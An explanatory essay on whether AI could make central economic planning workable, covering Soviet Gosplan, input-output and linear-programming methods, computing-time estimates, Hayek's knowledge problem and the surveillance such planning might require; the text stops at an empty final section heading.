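# Surveillance, Central Planning and Agreement Between States in an AI-Managed Economy

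## The claim and the kinds of planning it concerns

Under central planning, one authority decides how to allocate an economy's resources, instead of leaving allocation to exchange among independent owners. The best-known case is the Soviet Union, which planned its economy from 1928 until its last years. Its stagnation and collapse persuaded most economists that central planning fails in a complex economy. Advances in artificial intelligence have reopened the question. In an AI-managed economy, AI systems would set, or bindingly adjust, the quantities or prices that determine where resources go. Supporters think such systems could succeed where Soviet officials failed. A common reply is that planning a whole economy requires more than computing power. It would also require pervasive monitoring of the population, as well as agreement between states, because goods, money and people cross borders.

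The claim reached a wide audience in August 2026, when Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s European economics commentator, argued that AI could make a socialist planned economy possible in this century. Sandbu started from the socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920 and concerns whether an economy without markets for capital goods can allocate resources rationally. The extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) opens with Sandbu's observation that nearly everyone expects AI to bring a more intense capitalism and that people disagree mainly about the remedies. Sandbu suggests that this may be a failure of imagination, and that if AI delivers even part of what its promoters promise, it could serve a kind of planning that was "never remotely realistic" before.

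*No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, Streetwise Professor's scathing reply to Sandbu, quotes the central sentence, in which Sandbu credits AI with the promise of "transcending price information altogether". Market prices summarise what people want and what things cost to make. Software that predicted both directly, person by person and plant by plant, might do better than prices. Sandbu's evidence is that AI can already collect prices and quantities from vast numbers of transactions, and that behavioural algorithms are uncannily good at working out what individuals prefer. Such algorithms mostly learn from records of what particular people did, which is a problem for anyone who wants planning without surveillance.

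Also in August 2026, *The Economist* reported that Chinese economists were making a similar case. According to a second-hand account in Вести.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), some of them have ties to state planning, and they see AI as a cure for the Soviet planners' inability to analyse what people were buying. Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, describes a different hope in Pearls and Irritations' *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, that of a group of Chinese Marxists who expect robots to make goods so abundant that their exchange value collapses. If they are right, there will be less need to allocate goods carefully, but that would not show that a computer can allocate scarce goods well.

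New machines have revived the idea of central planning before. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) recounts how socialists since the 1930s have answered their critics by promising more computing power. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, and according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the proposal alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to set up a task force. The Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". More recently, Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy* quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who thinks AI offers the first real alternative to market signals because it can manage complex systems through intensive feedback.

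Planning and surveillance now appear together more often than they used to. The investment banker Victor Shvets, quoted in Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?*, believes that technology could soon let state planning deliver acceptable economic results while the state suppresses individual freedoms. IMF (2025) raises the question of whether a centralised authority could use AI to manage an economy, and its example of such an authority is China's "AI-driven surveillance state". Neither passage explains why planning and surveillance should go together. The link might be necessary, or it might exist only because the governments most interested in planning are also the most interested in watching people.

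### How Gosplan worked

The Soviet government founded Gosplan, its state planning agency, in 1921. The five-year plans got more publicity, but the annual plan governed day-to-day production. The party leadership chose the priorities, such as more steel or more housing, and Gosplan turned these into provisional output figures for each branch of industry. The ministry in charge of a branch divided its figure among its enterprises, the state-owned factories and mines. Each enterprise reported what it could produce and what inputs it would need, and the ministries sent the totals to Gosplan. After bargaining and revision, the government approved the plan and sent it back down as a legally binding order.

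In the middle of this process, Gosplan had to make the figures agree. Its main tool was the material balance, a two-sided account for a single product in physical units. One side listed the sources (current production, stocks and imports) and the other listed the uses. In a made-up balance for steel, mills can produce 100 million tonnes, and stocks and imports add 7 million. Requests for construction, machine-building, railways and exports total 115 million, so the plan is 8 million tonnes short. Gosplan could order the mills to produce more, but extra steel needs extra coal, ore and electricity, so the balances for those products would no longer agree. Extra coal also needs mining machines, which contain steel. Officials working by hand could follow this chain only a step or two. They often cut the allotment of a low-priority user or assumed that factories would manage with less steel per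 machine.

Gosplan drew up balances for about two thousand product groups and left finer detail to the ministries and supply agencies. A balance for "steel" covered many grades and shapes that cannot replace one another. According to Mises Wire, the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, it would take 30,000 years to finish one year's plan in full detail with every balance checked.

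Once the plan was in force, the authorities rationed inputs. A factory that wanted steel needed an official allocation as well as money, and the allocation usually named the supplier. Managers answered to the ministry for meeting output targets, and their bonuses depended on it. Households, outside periods of rationing, could spend their wages on whatever the shops held, at prices the state had fixed. Planners therefore gave detailed orders about production but learned what people wanted mainly from queues and unsold stock. A plan could balance on paper and still include goods that hardly anyone wanted. Вести.ru describes pyramids of tinned seaweed in Soviet shops, which resulted from the mass output set by the 1981–85 plan.

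This was command planning, in which the plan is an order and a manager who ignores it faces a penalty. Under indicative planning, a government publishes targets or forecasts and encourages firms to follow them through cheap credit, subsidies and consultation, but a firm may decline. France used such plans for decades after 1946. A document called a "plan" may be of either type. According to the summary in Sinification's *October Digest*, the Chinese scholar Yan Yilong holds that China's five-year plans have moved from their Soviet prototype to a broad framework that combines central direction with consultation, though Yan also speaks of binding commitments. Lowy Institute's *Chinese ambassador’s rosy pitch masks Xi’s top-down power play* treats the current plan as a statement of political intent and security strategy, quite unlike Maoist central planning.

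This distinction limits the argument, including the reply about surveillance, to binding decisions. If a government only uses AI to produce better forecasts, and firms may ignore them, it has no plan to enforce and is not running an AI-managed economy in the sense used here.

### Quantities, prices and corrections

Binding decisions come in several forms, and a loaf of bread is enough to show the difference.

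Under **quantity planning**, the authority tells producers what to make and which inputs they receive. For example, it orders a town's bakery to bake 10,000 loaves a day and allots it five tonnes of flour, electricity, and fuel for the vans. If the townspeople prefer rolls, the bakery has to wait for a new order. Gosplan planned industry this way.

Under **price planning**, the authority sets prices and producers choose quantities. For example, it sets the price of a loaf at €2 and a kilogram of flour at 60 cents, and the baker decides how much to bake. The authority raises the price of bread if shops sell out early, so that bakers bake more and shoppers buy less, and lowers it if loaves go stale. Lange and Abba Lerner proposed schemes of this general kind in the 1930s.

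**Price correction** leaves market prices in place and adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction. For example, bakers, millers and shoppers settle their own prices, but the authority estimates that smoke from the ovens and vans does ten cents' worth of harm to the neighbours per loaf, so it adds a ten-cent tax to each loaf sold. Strictly speaking, this isn't central planning, because most allocation still happens through exchange among independent owners. It is part of an AI-managed economy, though, if an AI system sets the correction and nobody can opt out.

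These arrangements require very different amounts of knowledge. To issue good orders, the quantity planner must know about recipes, ovens, flour stocks and appetites, and the equivalent for every other product at the same time. The price planner can do much of its job by watching for shortages and surpluses. The authority making a correction needs an estimate of the harm and a record of sales.

A lighter intervention in the economy can require more information about people than a heavier one. A flat tax of ten cents a loaf can be collected without identifying buyers. But an AI system that computes a separate correction for each purchase, with a subsidy that depends on the buyer's income and health, must identify the buyer every time. A planner who sets quantities can find out how many loaves a town eats by counting loaves, without knowing who eats them.

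Real systems also mix the forms. In the United States, regional grid operators run central auctions for electricity, which Streetwise Professor compares to the scheme of Lange and Lerner. Sellers submit offers and buyers submit bids for each location and hour, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. An optimisation program then decides which plants should run and how much power goes where, based on the terms the participants submitted. This shows that central allocation does not always require constant observation of individuals. However, electricity is a single, well-metered product, so the example is weak evidence about other goods and services, such as shoes or surgery.

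### Data about production and data about people

"Monitoring" can mean collecting production data or surveilling a population, and the reply tends to merge the two. Production data cover stocks, flows, machines and capacity, and need not identify any person. Population surveillance is the continuous collection of data on identifiable people's conduct, purchases, work or opinions. A bakery's till can record that the shop sold 312 rye loaves on Tuesday and, if linked to a payment card, that a particular customer has bought one every week since March.

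Chile tried to plan with the first sort of data. In the early 1970s, its socialist government brought in the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help design a system called Cybersyn. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes how factories would send production data to a central network and planners would follow the economy from an operations room. According to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), the information concerned factories, raw materials and production plans. Pinochet's coup ended the project before anyone could learn whether this information was enough to make it work, so Cybersyn is evidence only of what planners thought they needed.

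The line between data about production and data about people is blurry in places. Output figures for a bakery run by one woman also describe her work, and a log of machine hours becomes a record of a worker once someone adds the shift rota. Still, most of the data Gosplan put into a material balance was clearly about production.

A second distinction is between a strict precondition of planning and a likely consequence of it. A precondition is something no plan could work without. Nobody can allocate flour, for example, without some idea of how much there is. A likely consequence tends to follow once a plan exists, but a state could in principle prevent it. An agency that holds everyone's shopping records may pass them to the police, but a law or a technical design might stop it. Critics who cite the Soviet security services as proof that planning requires surveillance have usually shown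 less than that, because a ruling party that allows no opposition has reasons to watch its citizens whether or not it plans the economy. The Soviet case would support the claim that surveillance is a precondition only if Soviet planning could not have worked without it.

### The argument in six premises

Gmeiner and Harper ask whether AI could plan an economy, and complain that earlier writers on both sides did not fully examine what such a system could and could not do. The reply about surveillance and states has a similar weakness, because people usually state it in a sentence without spelling out its six premises.

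1. **A planner without market prices needs facts about wants and production.** In a market, as the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) explains with Friedrich Hayek's example, the price of tin rises when tin becomes scarcer, and that tells users what they need to know. A planner who gives up such prices has to find out in some other way how scarce tin is and who could do without it.
2. **Those facts require watching people.** Wants show up in what people do, and much knowledge about production sits with the people who do the work.
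3. **People misreport and evade, so the authority must police the plan.** A manager who wants an easy target understates what the factory can make. A baker with a flour allotment sells some of it on the side.
4. **Policing erodes consent.** People who live under inspection and penalties stop accepting that the authority has a right to decide.
5. **A plan in one state comes undone across its borders, so states must agree.** If the authority holds bread at half the price that a neighbouring country pays, traders will carry bread over the border.
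6. **Agreements between states meet the same problems of information and enforcement.** Governments can misreport too, and there is rarely anyone above them to impose a penalty.

Some of the premises are independent of each other. The argument holds that planners need surveillance both to learn what people want and can do and to catch those who cheat. A supporter of planning who shows that anonymous sales counts reveal wants well enough has answered only the first of these reasons. The premise about borders depends on neither. Even if a plan ran entirely on stock counts and everyone in the country reported honestly, buyers from neighbouring countries would still take its cheap bread.

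The premises also differ in the kind of claim they make. Most assert that something is necessary, so a single plan that worked without it would be strong evidence against them. The premise about consent asserts a tendency, so a few planned economies with contented populations would weaken it without refuting it. How far each premise applies also depends on the form of planning. All six apply to quantity planning. Price correction keeps market prices, so the premise about missing facts barely applies to it, but the problem of tax evasion clearly does.

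The conclusion about states depends most on the last premise, which implies that governments may be unable to reach the agreement the plan requires. Without that premise, the need for agreement would be a burden, perhaps a large one, that governments could choose to accept. A single world authority would remove the border problem, but it would have to learn the wants of the whole world and police its plan everywhere, so the first four premises would apply on a larger scale.

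## How a plan is calculated

Gosplan's officials could trace a steel shortage back only a step or two, through coal and mining machines. In the 1930s Wassily Leontief and Leonid Kantorovich found ways to follow such chains to the end. Leontief's input-output analysis calculates the total output an economy needs to deliver a chosen list of goods. Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, developed linear programming, which also chooses among different ways of making those goods. Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973 and Kantorovich won it in 1975, as Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) note in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*.

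### Leontief's equation

An invented economy produces two goods, steel and coal. Making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.4 tonnes of coal. Making a tonne of coal uses up 0.3 tonnes of steel and 0.1 tonnes of coal. Final users, such as households and exporters, want 60 tonnes of steel and 30 tonnes of coal. The planner must calculate how much of each good to produce in total to supply both the final users and the mills and mines themselves.

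Leontief's equation is x = Ax + d. Here d is final demand, (60, 30), and x is the unknown total, or gross output. A is the table of recipes, with a row for each good used and a column for each good made, so its first row is 0.2, 0.3 and its second row is 0.4, 0.1. The term Ax is whatever the producers themselves use up. Written out for this economy, the equation becomes two:

- steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × coal + 60
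- coal = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × coal + 30

The only solution is 105 tonnes of steel and 80 tonnes of coal.

| | Used in making steel | Used in making coal | Final users | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 21 | 24 | 60 | 105 |
| Coal (tonnes) | 42 | 8 | 30 | 80 |

Each row is a material balance of the kind Gosplan drew up, and here both rows balance at once. Working in rounds shows where the extra 45 tonnes of steel go. Producing the 60 tonnes of steel and 30 tonnes of coal for final users takes 21 tonnes of steel and 27 of coal. Producing those inputs takes another 12.3 tonnes of steel and 11.1 of coal, and the next round takes about 6 tonnes of each. The rounds keep shrinking, and the totals, including the tonnes for final users, approach 105 tonnes of steel and 80 of coal. An official who stopped after two rounds of inputs would order about 12 tonnes too little of each.

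The rounds shrink only if production doesn't use up everything the economy makes. The usual test, given in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), is that the largest eigenvalue of A (roughly, the ratio of each round of inputs to the previous one) must be below 1. In the example it is 0.5.

This calculation needs recipes and a list of totals, none of which identify a person. The planner could take the totals from past sales. Inaccurate figures will distort the plan. For example, if a mine exaggerates its need for steel, the plan will set both outputs too high.

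The method also relies on many assumptions, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi lists in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012). The planner has already decided how much of everything to deliver. There is one way to make each good, in fixed proportions, with no substitutes and no savings from large-scale production. The equation also leaves out limits on resources, though a planner can easily check those afterwards. If the plan needs more coal than the 70 tonnes the mines can dig, the check will show the shortfall, but the equation doesn't help the planner decide whether to cut someone's order or switch to a furnace that burns less coal. A new product also has no column in the table until somebody has invented it and measured its recipe.

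Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) write in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that the first Soviet input-output model, built in 1960, covered only 157 products, too few to be much use for practical planning.

### Kantorovich and shadow prices

Linear programming finds the plan that scores highest on an objective, such as the total value of goods produced, without breaking any of a set of limits.

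Suppose a bakery has 100 kilograms of flour and 80 hours of oven time a day. A batch of bread takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour and is worth €8. A batch of cakes takes 1 kilogram and 2 hours and is worth €7. A batch of biscuits takes 2 kilograms and 2 hours and is worth €9. The best plan is to make 40 batches of bread and 20 of cakes, which use up all the flour and oven time and are worth €460. The plan includes no biscuits, even though they are worth the most per batch.

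Solving the plan also produces a shadow price for each scarce input, which is how much one more unit of it would improve the plan's objective. With one more kilogram of flour, the bakery could shift slightly towards bread and raise the value of its goods by €3, to €463, so the shadow price of flour is €3. Similarly, an hour of oven time is worth €2. At those prices, the inputs cost €8 for a batch of bread and €7 for a batch of cakes, so both break even. The inputs for a batch of biscuits would cost €10, and the batch would lose €1.

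This pattern holds beyond bakeries. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) restates Kantorovich's theorem for an imagined economy in which no human works. Many processes turn inputs into outputs, consumers buy the final goods at market prices, and the aim is to maximise consumption weighted by those prices. Some goods, such as engines that go only into cars, are never sold to consumers on their own and so have no market price. The theorem is that a plan cannot be improved by any small permissible change if and only if there are shadow prices for these goods at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

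McAllester concludes that a certain kind of central optimisation is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents. This is true in the limited sense that a planner who had found the best plan could replace orders with prices, such as €3 for flour and €2 for oven time, and no manager could gain by departing from the plan.

But it had to solve the whole problem to find those prices, and prices alone may not be enough to carry out the plan. The bakery breaks even on bread whether it makes 30 batches or 40, so a manager who looks only at profit has no reason to choose the right number. The theorem also describes the optimum without giving a method for reaching it. McAllester assumes fixed techniques and constant returns, and notes that consumer prices change with output, so the planner would have to keep measuring them. I don't think the theorem supports either side of the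 debate over central control, because it doesn't settle who should find the prices or how.

The plan also needs an objective before anyone can solve it. McAllester bases it on what people buy, and acknowledges that this gives the rich more influence than the poor. Kantorovich sometimes fixed the proportions of the goods in advance, say three nappies for every towel, and maximised output in those proportions. Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that somebody still has to choose the proportions. The method can accommodate aims that markets often neglect. If the planner adds a limit on smoke, the solution includes a shadow price for smoke, which could be used as the tax in a scheme of price correction.

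### Mises and Lange on missing prices

Shadow prices don't come from a market, so they are a problem for the argument that opened the socialist calculation debate. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) accepted that people under socialism could trade consumer goods, such as one cigar for five cigarettes, and could even use money. He objected that if the state owns all machines, raw materials and half-finished goods, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices.

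Mises's example was a new railway, which would make transport cheaper but take iron, coal, machinery and labour to build. In a market economy, an investor can express all of this in money and see whether the savings exceed the cost. A socialist authority would have a list of tonnes and hours that it could not add up. He also did not think it would help if a state coal syndicate "sold" coal to a state iron syndicate, because he held that real prices require separate owners.

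He also rejected hours of labour as a common unit. If two goods each take ten hours of work in total, but one contains twice as much of a scarce raw material, counting hours gives them the same value.

Kantorovich's method can handle both examples if the planner has the data. It gives the scarce material its own shadow price, and the railway authority can use shadow prices to add up iron, coal and labour. So Mises was wrong if he meant that capital goods could only be valued through exchange between owners. He accepted that an unchanging economy could manage without economic calculation, but thought no real economy was like that. Some of his later defenders base their case on this point. In Don Lavoie's reading, which Cottrell and Cockshott summarise and dispute, nobody can write down the right equations while techniques and tastes keep changing. Faster computers would not solve that problem,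 and the argument then depends on Hayek's claim about dispersed knowledge.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of Mises's economics. It states axioms about action, preference and scarcity, and uses the proof-checking language Lean to show that they are consistent. It leaves production, exchange, money and the policy-maker's problem to future work, so it does not prove that planning is impossible.

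Oskar Lange's 1936 reply proposed a form of price planning that avoided solving equations. Consumers shop freely, and a Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs by trial and error. Managers must use the cheapest method and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. Lange expected the Board's repeated adjustments to lead to prices at which supply equals demand. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, recalled that the idea was appealing because the Board would only have to watch the stocks in its warehouses. That would require only production data. Hayek answered that the Board would need an army of inspectors to check the managers' costs.

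Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that computers had made the trial and error unnecessary because they could solve the equations "in less than a second". He complained that markets adjust slowly, overshoot and may never settle, and that each price change makes some people richer and others poorer.

Lange was more cautious in the rest of the essay. He conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods. He thought the computer had a special role in long-term investment. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment will change, so he wanted planners to calculate future shadow prices instead. That would require data about future techniques and wants, which a faster computer does not supply.

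### How long the calculation would take

Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer, running 200 million instructions a second, would need to plan an economy with ten million products. Solving Leontief's equations by standard elimination would take about 1.5 million years. Starting with a guess and improving it in rounds would cut this to about three years. Most products directly use only tens or hundreds of others, so almost every entry in the table is zero, and a program that skips the zeros would finish in 17 minutes.

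Shalizi accepts that such methods work, and notes that mathematicians have known them since the early nineteenth century. He objects that they solve only the easy part of the problem, adding up the resources a plan requires, when the planner also has to choose the plan. Cockshott had acknowledged the difficulty in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, where he grants that Kantorovich's method works in principle but cites poor data, weak computers and computational complexity as obstacles in practice.

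Shalizi uses the best guarantee then available for linear programming, which is that the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. In 2012 a desktop computer could handle 12 million variables, about the number of distinct Soviet products, in a few minutes. Shalizi generously rounds this down to one second. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the planner must treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, and no known method makes finding the best prices easier than finding the best plan.

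Computers have since become much faster. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, consider Frontier, an American supercomputer that performs about 1.1 quintillion operations a second. At that speed, even the elimination that would have taken 1.5 million years would take less than three hours. They put a desktop processor at about five billion operations a second. If Frontier kept its full speed advantage over such a machine on Shalizi's problem, a thousand-year computation would take two or three minutes, or about half a day if the desktop's starting time were five minutes instead of one second.

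Those are best cases, because a supercomputer gets its speed from thousands of processors working at once, and Shalizi notes that planning problems may be hard to divide among them. If the planner divides the economy into parts, each part starts to resemble a firm, and something must coordinate the parts. But the n^3.5 rule is an upper limit, so real problems may be easier.

The level of detail matters more than either consideration. If the planner distinguishes a million combinations of place and date instead of a thousand places, the same calculation would take Frontier more than 100,000 years. Present computers have therefore removed the objection to solving Leontief's equations for a whole economy and greatly weakened it for a fairly detailed linear plan, but it remains for a plan that specifies every good at every place and time. Shalizi's description of the difficulties as "about scale,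 not principle" still seems right.

Fixed costs are a separate problem because linear programming assumes that planners can scale every activity up or down smoothly. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a lot of fuel even if it carries one passenger, so planners cannot schedule half a flight. Without some such assumption, no general method reliably finds the best plan quickly. Shalizi adds that fixed costs also undermine the theorems about the efficiency of markets.

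The longest estimates of computing time are for a different problem, distributing goods among consumers with different tastes. In 2013 Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's top 500 supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to do this for 80,000 goods and six billion people. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, called this an imaginary planning problem and offered a method that would take about five minutes. Cwik and Engelhardt replied that the method treated each good separately, although a baseball bat is worth more to somebody who has a ball. Allowing for every such pair, they estimated that a supercomputer like Frontier would need 108,529 years for 373 million goods and 8.2 billion consumers, but just under a day if there were only 59,272 goods.

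The larger figure depends on every good affecting the value of every other good. If each affected only a hundred others, the same calculation would take about eleven days. The greater weakness is that few supporters of planning want to do this calculation. It assigns each item to a particular person, so the planner must know everyone's tastes in advance. Cottrell and Cockshott would instead pay people in labour tokens and let them choose in shops. The authority would adjust prices until goods sold, then expand production of goods whose price was high compared with the labour they contained. It would still plan production, and could do so without a record of each person's tastes, though Cwik and Engelhardt argue that relying on markets in this way means giving up central planning.

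### A simulated contest

The speed of calculation is a poor guide to whether a plan would serve people well. Fernández Salguero compared a planner with two markets in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's demand figures have an average error of about 3 per cent. It solves Leontief's equation, adjusts the result to fit capacity and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to profit margins and prices respond to shortages. The second market, called a "meta-market" in the paper, has smoother prices and more protection against shocks.

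A scoring program then combines eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. Across ten economies, the planner's mean loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner also had the lowest loss in five further economies set aside for testing. An automated search for conditions that would reverse the ranking found none.

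These results look decisive until one reads the author's own account of the design. Fernández Salguero says that the experiment does not establish the superiority of planning, and lists several choices that help the planner or weaken the tests:

- The planner uses the table of inputs, while market firms do not have to buy inputs according to it.
- In a typical economy, 40.7 per cent of sectors have no firm, and new firms cannot enter them.
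- The planner has a rule for supplying essential goods, which the scoring program rewards, and the markets have no equivalent.
- Most of the economies set aside for testing come from the same families as the original ten.
- Some of the program's checks always pass because the code simply marks them as true.
- The planner's score for violating rights is always zero.

The scoring program also has an accounting problem, because it compares the planner's gross output with final demand. In the steel and coal example, this would mean counting all 105 tonnes of steel as available to final users, even though the mills and mines need 45 tonnes of it themselves.

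The fixed score for rights matters most to the argument about surveillance, because the program would record no harm to anyone's rights no matter how the simulated planner obtained its information. The search for bad outcomes could therefore never find such harm. Fernández Salguero proposes that a better model derive rights violations from what the planner does, including how intensively it watches people.

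## Whether AI can gather the knowledge that markets use

The simulated planner in that contest had good figures for final demand because the experimenter supplied them. Friedrich Hayek thought no real planner could get figures that good. His article "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) remains the standard objection to central planning, and much of the current dispute about AI and planning is about whether machine learning has overcome it.

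### What Hayek argued

Hayek granted that if one person knew every resource, technique and want, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic, but he denied that anyone could know all this. In a passage that Acemoglu quotes in Project Syndicate, Hayek describes the relevant facts as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by different people. Many concern what he called the particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which journeys will be half empty next week, and a warehouse manager knows about surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Such facts go out of date quickly, and Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly how to adapt to change. He therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide, using prices to learn what they needed to know about the rest of the economy.

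People now conflate three claims attributed to Hayek. The first is that the knowledge markets use is dispersed, so that millions of people each hold a little of it. The second is that it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words or data. The third and most radical is that some of it does not exist until people trade and gain or lose from the result.

Hayek makes the claim about dispersal most plainly in the 1945 article. His remark there that this knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" points towards what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later called tacit knowledge. Hayek developed the claim about exchange mainly in his later work on competition. AI might answer one of these claims without answering another. For example, sensors that reported every warehouse's stock would greatly reduce the problem of dispersal, but they would provide no information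 about a product that nobody has yet tried to sell.

### Dispersed knowledge

AI has weakened the claim about dispersal more than the others. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream. Walmart's headquarters can now reverse that advantage by running machine learning on detailed till data, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025). Many factory machines also send data on their condition in real time. Often only the law stops such data from reaching a central computer, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* (Gmeiner and Harper).

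Craig Pirrong, who writes the Streetwise Professor blog, replies to Sandbu that this information is still only a small part of what people use to make decisions. They also use knowledge of local changes, such as a machine breaking or somebody finding a better way to run it. Sales records don't show how much a person would give up for a free afternoon. Employees also know much that their employers don't, and companies design accounting systems and pay schemes to get them to reveal it. If a firm has trouble learning what its own staff know, a planner in charge of every firm will too.

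That last objection is good, though it is more about why people withhold information than about what AI can do. Pirrong is less convincing when he argues that AI can't keep up because it learns from past data. A model trained last year can read this morning's stock figures. How current its information is depends on how often somebody measures a thing and sends the result, which may be every second for a till and never for a badly drained corner of a field.

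Errors are a bigger worry. Gmeiner and Harper note that a manager who misreads noisy data harms one firm, whereas a planner's mistake can spread through the economy. Many products share the same raw materials, so a wrong figure for one input distorts the orders for everything made from it, and the distorted output then becomes part of the data for the next plan.

### Tacit knowledge

Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, stays upright through small steering corrections that few cyclists could describe. Polanyi was right that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, but self-driving cars work because engineers trained them largely on examples of driving. A machine can acquire a skill without an expert's explanation if it has enough examples of what experts did and how things turned out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig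 give workplace examples in which software learns from transcripts or from the eye movements of skilled staff.

The Cosmos Institute essay replies that driving is a narrow, physical task and that most business judgement is not. Its example is a bank manager who meets a local business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the contrast with earlier meetings. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that a model trained on video could do the same. Somebody had to choose what to record, so human judgement has already shaped the data. The manager also has her reputation at stake, which sharpens her attention.

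Neither reason shows that the model would be worse at predicting who repays. Bank managers also learn from colleagues what to look for, and a bank could test this by comparing the model with its managers on the next thousand loans. A stronger reason for doubt is that the bank's records show what happened to the people who got more time, but not how those it refused would have done. Until somebody extends such a loan and risks the money, nobody has that knowledge, even tacitly.

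A planner could also leave tacit knowledge with the people who have it. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil*, an essay in favour of planning, proposes combining algorithms with agreed protocols so that people's practical knowledge and values enter production decisions directly. A baker who can feel when dough is ready would still decide when to bake. This seems workable for a single bakery, but it helps less when the baker's judgement is relevant to a decision the central planner must make, such as whether the town needs a second oven.

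### A model of who should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a model of ownership. Two managers each run a café, and either a headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns their own. All three parties first put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds so that each receives its Shapley value. This is the average of what a party adds when the three join the business one at a time, in every possible order. Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could do without the others.

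The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much more an extra bit of effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the manager's product that she could realise without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds €60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is available. Let λ be 2, so that the hour adds €120 when headquarters directs both cafés, and let α be 0.2, so that it adds €12 if she works alone. In a third of the possible orders she joins last, and her reward there is the same whoever owns the cafés. In a sixth she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining half headquarters has not yet arrived, and she counts as being on her own. Leaving out the part that never changes, her reward for the hour is:

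- If she owns her café: 60/6 + 12/2 = €16.
- If headquarters owns both: 120/6 + 0 = €20.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive here, as it does whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 in this case. If she could realise half her product alone, the threshold would rise to 2.5, and owning the café would bring her €25 instead of €20. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés. Central ownership therefore always produces more in total when λ is above the threshold, and it can still produce more when λ is not.

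Hayek's point applies when each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. If headquarters owns both cafés but is working with only one manager, the other café adds nothing, because only its absent manager knows how to run it. The €120 falls to €60, and the manager's reward under central ownership falls from €20 to €10, compared with €16 if she owns her café. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better, however large the gains from coordination would otherwise be.

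If AI then turns the manager's knowledge into data, the knowledge can move with the café and the original condition applies again, so the centre wins whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

A second version of the model limits how much headquarters can process. If headquarters can handle K of N similar cafés, central ownership is sure to win when λ is greater than (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters could handle only ten cafés, but by just over 1.2 if it could handle all 100. AI raises K, since current models can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest.

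The algebra is sound, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real business, so the model only gives the conditions under which centralisation would be worthwhile. Their evidence is historical. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that the manager's job was to "execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and staff there came to choose what each store stocked. In American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today.

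Mrs. Fields and Walmart are direct evidence that computers can move decisions to the centre. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because a chain can grow through mergers or cheap bulk buying and still leave choices to its store managers. Ordinary information technology could also explain all of this evidence, without the kind of AI described in the model.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons to keep some decisions local. Software trained on past cases can fail on rare ones, and some people's tastes are too peculiar to predict. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program near the exchange or a rover on Mars has to act by itself. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but this expectation depends on their assumption that AI can do all the cognitive work that humans do.

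### From a firm to an economy

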